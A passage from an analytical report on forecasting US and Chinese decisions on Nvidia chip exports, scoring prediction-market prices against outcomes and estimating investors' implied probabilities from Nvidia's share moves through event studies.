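| 19 May | Beijing is still refusing imports | Kalshi: 7%, then 79%, that an H200 reaches mainland China in 2026 |
| 3 Jun | | Kalshi: 65% |
| 9 Jul | Press reports that Beijing will admit limited numbers | None found after 3 June |
| 18 Aug | *Financial Times* reports deliveries to the mainland | None found |
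| 17 Nov | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping | None found |
| 19 Nov | Remote-access rule takes effect | None found |

### Permission for chips better than the H200

Metaculus question 41343, *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, covered exports to China through 14 March 2026 and resolved No. About 1,800 people took part, whereas most chip questions on forecasting platforms drew fewer than 100. No dated record of their combined probability has turned up, so their forecast can't be scored. The resolution alone does not show that the crowd did well, because a forecast of 3% would get a Brier score of 0.001 and a forecast of 40% would get 0.16.

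The question's page lists eleven news items and arguments, each labelled as raising or lowering the probability. Nine are labelled "decreases". The most useful is that BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips above the H200 when it issued the January rule. After that, for the question to resolve Yes, the administration would have had to reopen a policy it had just issued, and do so within two months.

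Three of the other items concern Beijing's refusal to admit the H200, and their label is doubtful because that refusal has little direct effect on what Washington permits. It could even have raised the chance of a Yes if Washington had responded by offering a chip that China wanted more.

Manifold's question on Blackwell chips ran to the start of May 2026. Its probability had fallen from 47% to 11% by 7 February 2026, the date of the page copy that shows the lower figure. The 47% probably dates from between August and December 2025, because the question names the B30A and the list that shows 47% still included a question on whether permission would be granted by the end of 2025.

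Some of the fall would have happened without any news. The calendar calculation used for RAND question 1554 takes a price of 47% in mid-August, with 258 days left, down by 7 February, with 82 days left, to:

1 − 0.53^(82/258) = 18%

Starting from 47% on 31 December, the same calculation gives 35%. The actual price was lower than either figure, which fits the news of those months. The White House had blocked the B30A, Trump had excluded Blackwell from his December approval, and the January rule had covered chips only up to the H200.

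Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Washington still banned direct exports of Blackwell chips to China in July. The Manifold question should therefore have resolved No. If so, the 11% forecast scores 0.01 and the 47% forecast scores 0.22.

### Approved in Washington, refused in Beijing

Four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips. Bloomberg Law's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) explains that Sacks had supported the sales to make Huawei face American competition in China. The Chinese government was trying to build up Huawei, so it had good reason to refuse the chips.

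BIS attached conditions to its January rule that could also have slowed sales. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce the supply for American customers, and sales of each chip to China could not exceed half of its US sales. These terms come second-hand from Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026), a machine-written page about a Kalshi contract. Within days of the rule, the press reported that Chinese customs officers had blocked the chips.

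On 24 February, David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in total, but none had arrived.

Polymarket offered a contract that month on whether Washington would further loosen its export restrictions. Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* shows it at 10% on 18 May, with less than five days to run. The contract would resolve Yes only if there was a definite official announcement that the government would relax its restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment or other AI technology. Statements that officials were open to relief did not count, but an announcement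 of relief that would take effect later did.

This contract had $19,700 in trading volume and a 2-cent spread, so its price was fairly precise. No qualifying announcement has been found. If the contract resolved No, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. However, the forecast covered only US government action, so even a Yes would not have meant that any chips cleared Chinese customs.

Orrery's page also shows how automated price trackers can mislead. It lists eight hourly falls of 58 to 67 points within about 19 hours, but gives the price as unchanged over the week. The price would have had to recover between falls, so they are unlikely to reflect real changes in traders' confidence. More likely, the software recorded the midpoint of an order book that was briefly almost empty, or confused the Yes and No prices.

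### Kalshi's contract on deliveries

Kalshi's contract covered the arrival of H200s in mainland China, the stage that Beijing controlled. Under Kalshi's published rules, it would resolve Yes if a listed source confirmed that at least one H200 had physically reached the mainland after the contract opened and before 1 January 2027. Licences, orders, payments and statements of revenue did not count. Chips delivered to Hong Kong, or to a Chinese customer anywhere else outside the mainland, counted only if a source confirmed that they had later entered it.

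These criteria are unusually careful and avoid most of the confusion that followed the H20's return in 2025. They are also easier to meet than the title suggests, because one chip was enough, with or without a licence.

According to Octagon, the price jumped from 7% to 79% on 19 May and then moved between 79% and 87%. On 27 May the best bid was 80 cents and the best ask was 86. Another tracking site, ClearMarket, shows 65% on 3 June on its page *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* Two sites recorded high prices on different days, so the jump was probably real and not a fault like the one in Orrery's list.

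Traders put very little money into the contract, though. Octagon gives a total volume of $6,993 and open interest of $1,268, and ClearMarket shows $161 of trading in the 24 hours before its snapshot. ClearMarket's total volume is $5,340, less than the figure Octagon gave a week earlier. Total volume cannot fall over time, so the two sites must count it differently.

Octagon elsewhere describes its figure as a number of contracts. If that is correct and ClearMarket counts the dollars paid, most of the trading took place at the higher prices, because a contract bought for 7 cents adds only 7 cents to a dollar total. The 7% price would then have been based on even less money than the 79% price.

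### What the two prices implied about Beijing

The US and Chinese governments both had to agree before a licensed chip could reach the mainland. Leaving smuggling aside for now, the chance of a Yes was the product of three probabilities, as in the H20 example: that the US would allow the sale, that Beijing would allow it if the US did, and that a confirmed delivery would follow if both did.

By 18 May Washington had cleared the buyers, so a trader might have put the first term at 98%, allowing for a late change of mind. Suppose that she put the last term at 90%, since chips can be delayed and deliveries can go unreported. Her view of Beijing then follows from the price:

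At 7%: 0.07 / (0.98 × 0.90) = 8%

At 79%: 0.79 / (0.98 × 0.90) = 90%

To agree with the market both before and after the jump, she would have had to raise her estimate of the chance that Beijing would relent from 8% to 90% in a day. Good news from Washington could not justify the jump, because the chance of US approval was already close to 100%.

The middle term has to be conditional because Beijing was responding to what Washington did. Suppose that on 7 December a forecaster gave 30% to US permission, 40% to Beijing's and 90% to delivery, which makes 11%. Trump's approval the next day lifts the first term to 95%. If nothing else changes, the chance of a delivery becomes:

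0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 34%

If the approval also convinces her that Beijing will see the chips as a threat to Huawei, she might cut the middle term to 25%, which makes her forecast 21%. The approval still roughly doubles her forecast, but investors and journalists who treated it as the reopening of the Chinese market ignored most of the remaining risk.

### Explanations for the jump

Octagon gives two contradictory accounts of the jump on 19 May. In one, it attributes the jump to news that the Commerce Department had approved licences for Chinese buyers. In the other, it finds no news or social media activity that explains the move, and calls a rise counter-intuitive at a time when Beijing was blocking purchases.

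The licence explanation is weak because Reuters had reported the clearances five days earlier and Kalshi's rules expressly excluded licences. A trader who had not read the rules might still have bought because of the headline, but that purchase would not have been a forecast of Beijing's behaviour.

A trader may have known that Beijing was about to soften. The first public sign came seven weeks later, but officials or Chinese technology companies could have been discussing it in May. There is no evidence that anyone traded on such knowledge, and the potential profit was small for the risk. Even a trader who bought 1,268 contracts at an average of 40 cents would have made only about $760.

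A more interesting possibility is that a buyer had read the rules closely. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* lists smuggled H200s among the chips already in China. A credible report that one more had arrived after the contract opened could arguably have produced a Yes without Beijing's consent. Suppose that the licensed route had a 44% chance of success and that, if it failed, there was a 30% chance of a confirmed smuggling case. The total would be:

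0.44 + 0.56 × 0.30 = 61%

On those assumptions 7% was far too cheap. Proving when a smuggled chip crossed the border is difficult, however, so 30% may be generous.

Manifold's price for a related event also suggests that Kalshi's 7% was low. On 9 May, Manifold traders gave a 24% chance that Nvidia would resume selling its top GPUs to China by April 2027. Such sales would almost certainly put at least one H200 in mainland China, so the Kalshi contract should have had the higher price, after allowing for Manifold's deadline being three months later. But the Manifold question had its own problems of definition, and few people traded either market.

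The order book was so thin that one person could have moved the price this far. If traders were offering only 400 contracts below 79 cents, at an average of 40 cents, one buyer could have bought them all for $160, about as much as was traded in a whole day in early June. The jump was therefore probably due to one or a few small purchases, though nobody has established the reasons for them. The later fall to 65%, with no known change in Beijing's position, is consistent with this explanation.

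### Which report settled the contract

Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* on 9 July that Beijing planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s. The Information had reported the day before that ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek had also heard that approvals were coming, and that buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts quoted by Feng saw the plan as a compromise that would ease a shortage of computing power while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

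Several later statements could have settled Kalshi's contract:

| Date | Statement | Enough for a Yes? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Jul | US official: a "very small quantity" has reached the mainland and Hong Kong | Unclear, because he gave no separate figure for the mainland |
| 18 Aug | *Financial Times*: ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 chips in the mainland | Yes, if anonymous sources can confirm a delivery |
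| Early Nov | Reuters: about 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong | No |
| 17 Nov | Nvidia: $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter | No, because revenue does not prove delivery |

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the number of chips was "trivial". Quaggin presents Kessler's testimony as evidence of the first deliveries since the approval. A strict reader of the rules could object that all the chips might have been in Hong Kong.

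Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters article, cites a *Financial Times* report that small batches had entered mainland China in the weeks before, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. Washington had cleared the Chinese buyers to purchase up to 100,000 chips each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the hardware outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that China's economic planning agency had to approve each purchase, and that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers.

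This is the earliest known report that clearly meets the criteria, and according to Octagon, Kalshi accepts major news outlets as sources. No record of the settlement has turned up, so Kalshi may have acted on Kessler's testimony in July, the August report or something else. In June, ClearMarket had given the contract a C for clarity because its rules named several sources but included no way to resolve disagreements between them.

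Given a Yes resolution, the 7% price scores 0.86, the 79% price 0.04 and the 65% price 0.12. The 65% price is the fairest test of foresight because it is the last known price before The Information's report in July, the first credible sign that Beijing would relent. Its score is respectable for a market with almost no money in it. But nobody knows why the price rose from 7%, so the score gives little reason to trust the next thin market that jumps without news. A supplier who checked the contract on 18 May would have concluded that deliveries were very unlikely.

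### Nvidia's halt

Sales grew quickly after Beijing relented a little. Nvidia's sales of all licensed Hopper products came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, four times the number the *Financial Times* had counted in August. Some of the extra chips may have reached the mainland later, since AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Customers may have bought and kept others outside the mainland.

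On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. There is no known prediction market on such a halt. Such a market would have needed precise wording, because Kress did not give the date of the last shipment or rule out starting again. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as about to happen, but her words could also mean that shipments had stopped weeks before.

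The cause of the halt is equally uncertain. Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned five days earlier. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls and national security on the day of the halt, and that its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was changing the company's market. These events suggest caution about Washington, but Beijing was also still withholding approval for large imports, and Nvidia had little reason to add to the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

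A forecast of further deliveries now needs a term for Nvidia's own willingness to ship. With illustrative chances of 90% that US permission lasts, 40% that Beijing approves more imports and 30% that Nvidia then resumes, the result is:

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 11%

Huang's return on 23 November may have raised the last term, but he has no control over the other two.

### The November rule and the position in December

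Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). Beijing had been telling companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland, which was making offshore computing more useful just as Washington restricted it.

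Forecasters had considered this kind of restriction, but the known questions did not cover the rule that imposed it. RAND question 1679, on new controls, closed on 31 July, almost sixteen weeks before the rule. The Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on chip export bills required Congress to pass a law, so a trader who correctly expected limits on rented chips and bought a contract on the Remote Access Security Act could have gained nothing from the rule.

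The US government went further on 23 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement, by blacklisting the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised to investigate Nvidia's executives and the administration once his party takes control of Congress in January. Huang was due to testify on export controls before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

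Commentary from Beijing gave little support to investors who saw his return as a sign of easier sales. The state-backed *Global Times* warned readers not to expect looser American controls and urged China to rely on its own chips. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, expected the new Congress to push for tighter controls. No announcement has turned up that Washington has withdrawn the January rule, so BIS can apparently still license H200 sales case by case. However, China restricts imports of the chip, and Nvidia has stopped shipping it there.

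## Working out a probability from Nvidia's share price

No prediction market on the H20 ban seems to have existed beforehand, but Nvidia's shares traded throughout. One can estimate how likely investors thought the ban was before the news by comparing how far the shares moved when it came out with how far they would have moved if nobody had expected it.

### Measuring the abnormal return

Economists measure a share's reaction to news with an event study. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual steps. The analyst first chooses an event window, the period over which to measure the share's move. It normally includes the day after the announcement, because companies often publish news after the stock market closes. Nvidia did so on 15 April 2025, so 16 April was the first full trading day after the news.

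A longer window can capture the effect of leaks, but it also includes unrelated news. A window starting on 9 April, when officials first told Nvidia about the licence requirement, would cover a week of tariff turmoil and the news, reported by Fidelity, that Nvidia planned to build AI servers worth up to $500 billion in the United States.

The next step is to work out how the share would have moved without the news. The most common method, the market model, uses a straight line:

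normal return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily drift and β is the percentage by which it typically moves when the market moves 1%. The analyst estimates both from earlier prices, such as those of the 120 trading days before the window. The estimate excludes the window so that the event can't distort the normal return. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return.

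Suppose a $100 share has no drift and a β of 2. The government bans one of the company's products, and the share falls 8% on a day when the market falls 1%. The normal return is −2%, so the abnormal return is −6%, or −$6.

### From a price move to a probability

Let *V* be the value of the share without a ban and *D* the ban's full effect, so that the share is worth *V* − *D* with one. Investors who put the chance of a ban at *p* will pay *V* − *pD*. When the ban becomes certain, the price falls by:

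*m* = (*V* − *pD*) − (*V* − *D*) = (1 − *p*) × *D*

Rearranging gives the probability before the news:

*p* = 1 − *m*/*D*

If the full effect in the example is $8, the $6 fall implies a probability of 1 − 6/8 = 25%. The share would have been worth $102 without the ban and $94 with it. Weighted by their probabilities, these values give the $100 that investors were paying (0.75 × 102 + 0.25 × 94 = 100).

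Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, take the probability from a prediction market and solve the same equation for the full effect. When leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 percentage points on the afternoon of the 2004 US election, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell about 0.7%. That implies a full effect of 0.7/0.30, or 2.3%. In the evening his chance rose 65 percentage points and the futures rose 1.3%, which implies a full effect of 2.0%.

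Without the prediction market, a researcher would have had to guess the starting probability and choose a window. Snowberg and colleagues tried nine reasonable windows with three starting probabilities each. The 27 answers ran from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one matched their own estimate of 2.1%.

### Nvidia's fall on 16 April 2025

Nvidia closed at $104.49 on 16 April, down $7.71 or 6.9%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). The company had about 24.4 billion shares, so its market value fell by $188 billion from $2.74 trillion.

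Other news also pushed shares down. The S&P 500 fell 2.2%, and selling increased in the afternoon after gloomy remarks by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve. The Associated Press's *Stocks drop as Nvidia slides, Trump trade war thickens* (2025) adds that companies around the world were warning that the trade war had made their forecasts less certain.

A shorter window excludes Powell's remarks. Edwards (2025), in *Global stocks decline as U.S. imposes ban on Nvidia exports to China*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 5.7% in after-hours trading on 15 April. But after-hours trading is thinner, and that figure isn't adjusted for movements in the wider market. The table compares the two windows, using illustrative values of β and assuming no drift.

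| Window and adjustment | Fall | Loss of market value |
|---|---|---|
| After hours on 15 April, unadjusted | 5.7% | $156 billion |
| Close to close, unadjusted | 6.9% | $188 billion |
| Close to close, β = 1 | 4.7% | $129 billion |
| Close to close, β = 1.5 | 3.6% | $99 billion |
| Close to close, β = 2 | 2.5% | $68 billion |

A β of 1 is probably too low, because Nvidia's shares tend to swing more than the market. But a high β may subtract some of the ban's effect, since Nvidia is part of the S&P 500. If Nvidia made up 6% of the index, its fall would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the index's 2.2% drop. Using an index of chip companies would make this problem worse. That index fell 4.1%, partly because the restrictions hit other firms too. AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million, and its shares fell 7.4%.

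### Estimating the full effect

The $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia announced is far too small to serve as *D*. After tax at 16.5%, the rate Nvidia later forecast for the next quarter, it would cost about $4.6 billion, or 19 cents a share. The share price fell by about forty times that amount, so investors must have been worried mainly about future sales. CME Group reported that analysts expected further losses in later quarters if the restrictions lasted.

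A better estimate starts from Nvidia's Chinese revenue. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in China for $17.1 billion, or 13.1% of its revenue, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*. Game Industry Library gives the company's net income for that year as $72.9 billion, which is 55.9% of revenue. At that margin, the Chinese sales earned about $9.6 billion. Investors were paying 37.6 times a year's profit for the whole company, so at the same rate the Chinese business was worth:

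*D* = $17.1 billion × 0.559 × 37.6 = about $360 billion

With the $99 billion fall from the table, the formula gives:

*p* = 1 − 99/360 = 73%

This *D* may be too high. Some of the Chinese revenue came from products that Nvidia could still sell, such as gaming cards. Investors also had reason to pay less than 37.6 times profit for a business that Congress, a later president or Beijing could shut down.

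It may also be too low. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from a later annual report, gives the same year's revenue from China as $25.0 billion when sorted by customers' headquarters. That basis fits the ban better, because the licence requirement also covered Chinese companies' operations abroad, but investors did not have the figure in April 2025. They knew, however, that demand was growing. When the ban became public, Nellis recalled a February Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were increasing their H20 orders. Some of those orders were for stockpiling, though, which would have reduced later sales.

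The next table shows the probability for several values of *D*. In the second and third rows, *D* is the charge plus the $9.6 billion Chinese profit for one year and ten years, respectively.

| What the ban would cost Nvidia | *D* | *p* if *m* = $68 billion | *p* if *m* = $99 billion | *p* if *m* = $156 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge alone | $4.6 billion | Below zero | Below zero | Below zero |
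| The charge and one year of profit | $14 billion | Below zero | Below zero | Below zero |
| The charge and ten years of profit | $100 billion | 32% | 1% | Below zero |
| The whole Chinese business, by billing | $360 billion | 81% | 73% | 57% |
| The whole Chinese business, by headquarters | $525 billion | 87% | 81% | 70% |

On these figures, investors may have thought the ban almost impossible or very likely. The higher probabilities are hard to reconcile with the news at the time, since NPR had reported on 9 April that the White House had put the ban on hold. Suppose investors instead agreed with the illustrative forecaster who cut her estimate to 37% after reading that report. The full effect, *D*, would then be 99/(1 − 0.37), or about $157 billion. That is about 16 times a year's Chinese profit, a believable price for a business at such political risk. But this calculation can't confirm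 the probability, because it assumes the probability in order to find *D*, and one price move is not enough to determine both.

The formula also assumes that the announcement settled the matter. Fidelity noted that it was unclear how many licences the government might grant, if any. If investors still saw a 20% chance after the announcement that Nvidia would keep its Chinese sales, the $99 billion fall reflects a rise to 80%, not to 100%. With a *D* of $360 billion, the earlier probability would be:

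0.80 − 99/360 = 53%

That is 20 points lower than before, and the change is unrelated to Nvidia's accounts. The same issue arose in 2004, when Bush's price stayed between 90% and 95% after television networks had called Ohio, the decisive state, for him.

### When the probability is negative

A probability below zero means that the shares fell by more than the assumed full effect. If *D* is $100 billion and the after-hours loss is $156 billion, then:

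*p* = 1 − 156/100 = −56%

Even if the ban had surprised everyone, it would explain only $100 billion of that loss. Either the ban hurt Nvidia more than the estimate of *D* implies, or investors were also reacting to something else.

Tariffs are one candidate. Adjusting for the market removes news that affects all companies in proportion to their β, but a chip designer that relies on Asian factories may suffer more from a trade war than its β suggests. Fear of further controls is another. The notice to Nvidia covered any future chip that matched the H20's bandwidth, and it showed that the administration would impose controls within days of reportedly backing away from them. Investors could reasonably have concluded that Nvidia's next product for China, or its sales to other countries, had also become less safe. Whether such fears belong in *D* depends on the question. They are a consequence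 of the ban, but an estimate based only on Chinese revenue leaves them out.

Contamination can be just as large when the resulting probability looks reasonable, and an analyst can't detect it from that figure alone. If $40 billion of the $99 billion fall came from fears about other markets, the ban accounts for $59 billion, and with a *D* of $360 billion the probability rises from 73% to 84%.

### When the shares hardly move

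A small fall in Nvidia's share price has two opposite explanations. If the company loses $10 billion in market value on the news of a ban, investors may have already thought a ban was 90% likely and would cost Nvidia $100 billion in value, or they may have been completely surprised by a ban that cost it only $10 billion.

The 2003 Iraq war is an example of the first. Justin Wolfers estimated that by mid-March, investors had already priced in about 95% of the war's effect on US shares, a loss of $1.1 trillion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War*. On those figures, only about $60 billion of the loss remained when the war became certain. An event study of that final news would have made the war look almost harmless to investors.

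*What Were the Odds?* (Langer and Lemoine, 2020) reports the same problem in the oil market. Prices barely reacted when the oil exporters' group OPEC failed to agree on new production quotas in December 2015 and June 2016. After allowing for how strongly traders had expected those failures, Langer and Lemoine found that the meetings were among the more important of the 13 they studied.

### Estimating the effect from a prediction market

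An analyst can avoid guessing *D* if a prediction market tracks the event for long enough. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, did this before the invasion. Traders on Tradesports, an Irish betting exchange, could buy contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date. The economists took the price as the probability of war and compared it with the S&P 500 from September 2002 to February 2003, fitting the line:

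change in S&P 500 = *a* + *b* × change in the probability of war

The slope *b* is the effect of moving from no chance of war to certainty, so it takes the place of *D*. Measured over five trading days, it was −0.145. A 10-point rise in the probability went with a fall of about 1.5% in the index, which implies that war would lower US share prices by about 15%. The June contract had traded only between 37% and 80%, so the 15% estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

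The five-day period matters because the slope was only −0.035 with one-day changes. The contract sometimes responded late to news, and the price of its last trade could move between the bid and the ask without any change of opinion. Errors of this kind pull the slope towards zero. As a check, Leigh and colleagues compared the contract with the odds of war that the journalist William Saletan published in *Slate*, and found a correlation of 0.88.

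For Nvidia, the analyst would compare the stock's abnormal returns with changes in the price of a contract on a chip ban. If a 10-point rise in the probability of a ban went with an abnormal fall of 0.6%, a move from no chance of a ban to certainty would imply a fall of 6%. An abnormal fall of 3.6% on the announcement would then imply that investors had previously put the probability of a ban at 1 − 3.6/6 = 40%.

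The same news has to move both the contract and the share price, but the contract doesn't have to move the shares itself. The estimate can be wrong if a third factor affects each of them separately. Snowberg and colleagues show that comparing the S&P 500 with Bush's odds over the whole 2004 campaign makes his re-election look worth as much as 24% to shareholders, instead of 2%, probably because a strong economy helped both shares and the sitting president. With chips, a trade truce could raise the odds of export licences and also ease fears about tariffs on Nvidia's suppliers. The slope would then overstate the value of the licences, because it would include the gain from lower tariff fears.

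Chip contracts seldom trade enough for these calculations. The three main Iraq contracts drew only about $163,000 in total, less than Polymarket's contract on Jensen Huang's return attracted in two days, but 2,500 to 3,000 people traded them and their prices changed often over four months. The spread on Polymarket's chip-law contract in April 2026 was so wide that the price could have jumped 70 points between two trades without any news. Most of the known movement in Kalshi's H200 contract came on a single day, so the slope would depend largely on whatever else moved Nvidia's shares that day.

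If a chip contract traded heavily enough, its price would already give the probability. Comparing it with Nvidia's share price would then be more useful for showing how much the decision mattered to the company.

### What option prices add

Options on Nvidia's shares trade far more heavily than any chip contract. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. If the strike is far below the current price, the put is worth something only if the shares might fall a long way.

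Langer and Lemoine use such options to find a probability without estimating *D*. If a put would be worthless without a ban and worth $1 with one, investors who thought a ban was 30% likely would pay 30 cents for it beforehand. Dividing the price before a ban by the price after it therefore gives the probability.

The method works only if the option would be nearly worthless without the event. In April 2025 a put on Nvidia also protected its owner against a tariff crash. Suppose that protection made the put worth 20 cents without a ban, and the put would be worth $1 with one. Investors who believed a ban had a 30% chance would have paid 0.30 × $1 + 0.70 × $0.20 = 44 cents. The ratio would then be 44%, not the 30% they believed. The ratio therefore gives an upper limit on the probability, which the share price alone does not.

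Their second method uses the variance of the share price, a measure of how widely investors expect it to swing, which analysts can work out from the prices of many options together. Uncertainty about a coming decision adds to the expected variance, and that part disappears once the decision is known. With two possible outcomes, the part that disappears is:

*v* = *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²

Since *m* = (1 − *p*)*D*, the unknown *D* cancels out:

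*p* = *v*/(*v* + *m*²)

If the shares fall 4% on the news and the expected variance drops by 4 squared percentage points, the probability was 4/(4 + 16) = 20%, where 16 is the square of the percentage fall. This calculation works only if investors know the date of the decision in advance and the shares are equally volatile afterwards whichever way it goes. It can't be used for the H20 notice, which came without warning.

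Langer and Lemoine tested both methods on the Republican sweep of the 2016 US election. Both gave about 12%, within the range of 7% to 26% from polling models, bookmakers and prediction markets. Both estimates are "risk-neutral" probabilities, so they include the extra amount people will pay for protection against bad times. A probability taken from share prices has the same bias, so it can overstate how likely investors thought a damaging event was.

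Option prices can also show the range of outcomes behind an average. Leigh and colleagues used them to estimate a 70% chance that war would cut the S&P 500 by up to 15%, a 20% chance of a fall between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of something worse. A single value of *D* hides such differences. For the H20, it would combine the chance that BIS soon granted licences with the chance that BIS went on to restrict every chip Nvidia could sell to China.

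## Comparing Nvidia's share price with the prediction markets

Few of the decisions on chip exports had a prediction market, but Nvidia's shares were trading during all of them. The table shows Nvidia's return, followed by the S&P 500's, on the first trading day after a leak and after the announcement. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are changes in the daily closing price, which any price history lists.

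| Decision | After the first leak | After the announcement | Prediction market | Which moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on the A800 and H800 | 28 Jun 2023: −1.8% / 0.0% | 17 Oct 2023: −4.7% / 0.0% | Question opened 7 Jul 2023; no daily record | Shares, on the leak |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No clear date | 13 Jan 2025: −2.0% / +0.2% | None found | Shares, on the announcement |
| H20 licence requirement | No clear date | 16 Apr 2025: −6.9% / −2.2% | None found | Shares, on the announcement |
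| Rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule | 7 May 2025: +3.1% / +0.4% | 13 May 2025: +5.6% / +0.7% | Manifold: 66%, later 3%; dates of the fall unknown | Unknown |
| Assurance on H20 licences | No leak found | 15 Jul 2025: +4.0% / −0.4% | None found | Shares, on the announcement |
| 15% share of H20 revenue | 11 Aug 2025: −0.4% / −0.3% | 12 Aug 2025: +0.6% / +1.1% | None found | No clear move |
| H200 approval | 8 Dec 2025: +1.7% / −0.3% | 9 Dec 2025: −0.3% / −0.1% | None found | Shares, on the leak |
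| Beijing admits some H200s | Jul 2026: no figure found | No formal announcement | Kalshi: 7% to 79% on 19 May 2026 | Contract, for unknown reasons |
| Remote-access rule | 10 Aug 2026 (possible leak): −3.1% by 12:55 p.m. / no figure found | Nov 2026: no separate figure | None found | Perhaps shares |
| Nvidia's halt to Hopper shipments | No leak found | 18 Nov 2026: no figure found | None found | Unknown |

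In most of these cases, Nvidia's shares moved first because no prediction market contract covered the event, so their lead is little evidence of foresight. The only price here that clearly moved before any public news was Kalshi's, which jumped seven weeks before the press reported that Beijing would admit some H200s, though one small buyer could have caused that jump.

The largest rise in the table is also hard to interpret. Nvidia's shares gained 5.6% on 13 May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to Saudi Arabia the same day. The 3.1% rise on 7 May, when the decision to end the rule leaked, is the better measure of what investors thought of that decision.

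### The H20's return in July 2025

Investors do not seem to have expected the H20 reversal. Nvidia's shares fell 0.5% on 14 July, before the company published its post late that evening. The next day they rose from $164.07 to $170.70, while the S&P 500 fell 0.4%. With a β of 1.5, one of the illustrative values used for April, the abnormal return was about 4.6%, or $185 billion in market value.

This rise helps a little with the April estimate, which depended on a guess about how much the ban would cost Nvidia. If H20 sales were worth less than 4.6% of the company, the news of their return could not have raised the shares by 4.6% on its own. The abnormal fall in April was 3.6% on the same β. If the H20 was worth the same share of the company in both months, investors in April had put the chance of a ban at no less than:

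1 − 3.6/4.6 = 22%

However, the result is sensitive to β. A β of 2 raises the minimum to 48%, and a β of 1 removes it, because the April fall is then larger than the July rise.

The August licences earned Nvidia only about $60 million, which makes the $185 billion rise in July look excessive in hindsight. But some of that rise may have reflected the chance of later approvals for better chips. Those approvals had become more likely because the administration had shown investors it would trade away a restriction it had justified on security grounds.

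### Why the revenue share barely moved the price

On Monday 11 August, the first trading day after the *Financial Times* reported the 15% arrangement, Nvidia fell 0.4% and the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. The news pushed Nvidia's price in opposite directions, because Nvidia would keep less of each sale but the government now had a financial reason to allow the sales. The small fall therefore does not show that investors had expected the fee or thought it trivial.

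A rough calculation shows how they could cancel out. Nvidia's net profit was about 56 cents per dollar of revenue in the financial year before the ban. A 15-cent fee costs about 12.5 cents after tax at 16.5%, which removes 22% of that profit. If investors had put the chance of substantial H20 sales at 60%, the share price would stay the same if the fee raised that chance to:

0.60 / 0.78 = 77%

A contract on whether the government would demand a share of the revenue would have jumped to nearly 100% on the same news, and a contract on licences might also have risen. Nvidia's share price reflected both developments together and barely moved.

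### Why the H200 approval moved it less than the H20

On the afternoon of 8 December 2025, reports appeared that Washington would permit H200 sales, and Trump posted his announcement after the stock market closed. Nvidia's shares gained 1.7% that day and lost 0.3% the next. An analyst who measured only the next day's move would have found no reaction to the announcement, because the news had leaked a few hours before it.

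With a β of 1.5, the abnormal return on 8 December was about 2.2%, less than half the July figure, although the H200 is far more powerful than the H20. Investors may have already expected the approval, since Trump had been discussing it for weeks. They may also have allowed for the 25% charge, or remembered that after Washington cleared the H20, Beijing told companies not to buy it. Each of these would lead to a small rise, so it's impossible to tell from the share price alone which explanation is right.

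### Chinese chipmakers as a check

Chinese AI chip designers compete with Nvidia for the same customers, so their share prices can help identify what kind of news moved Nvidia's share price.

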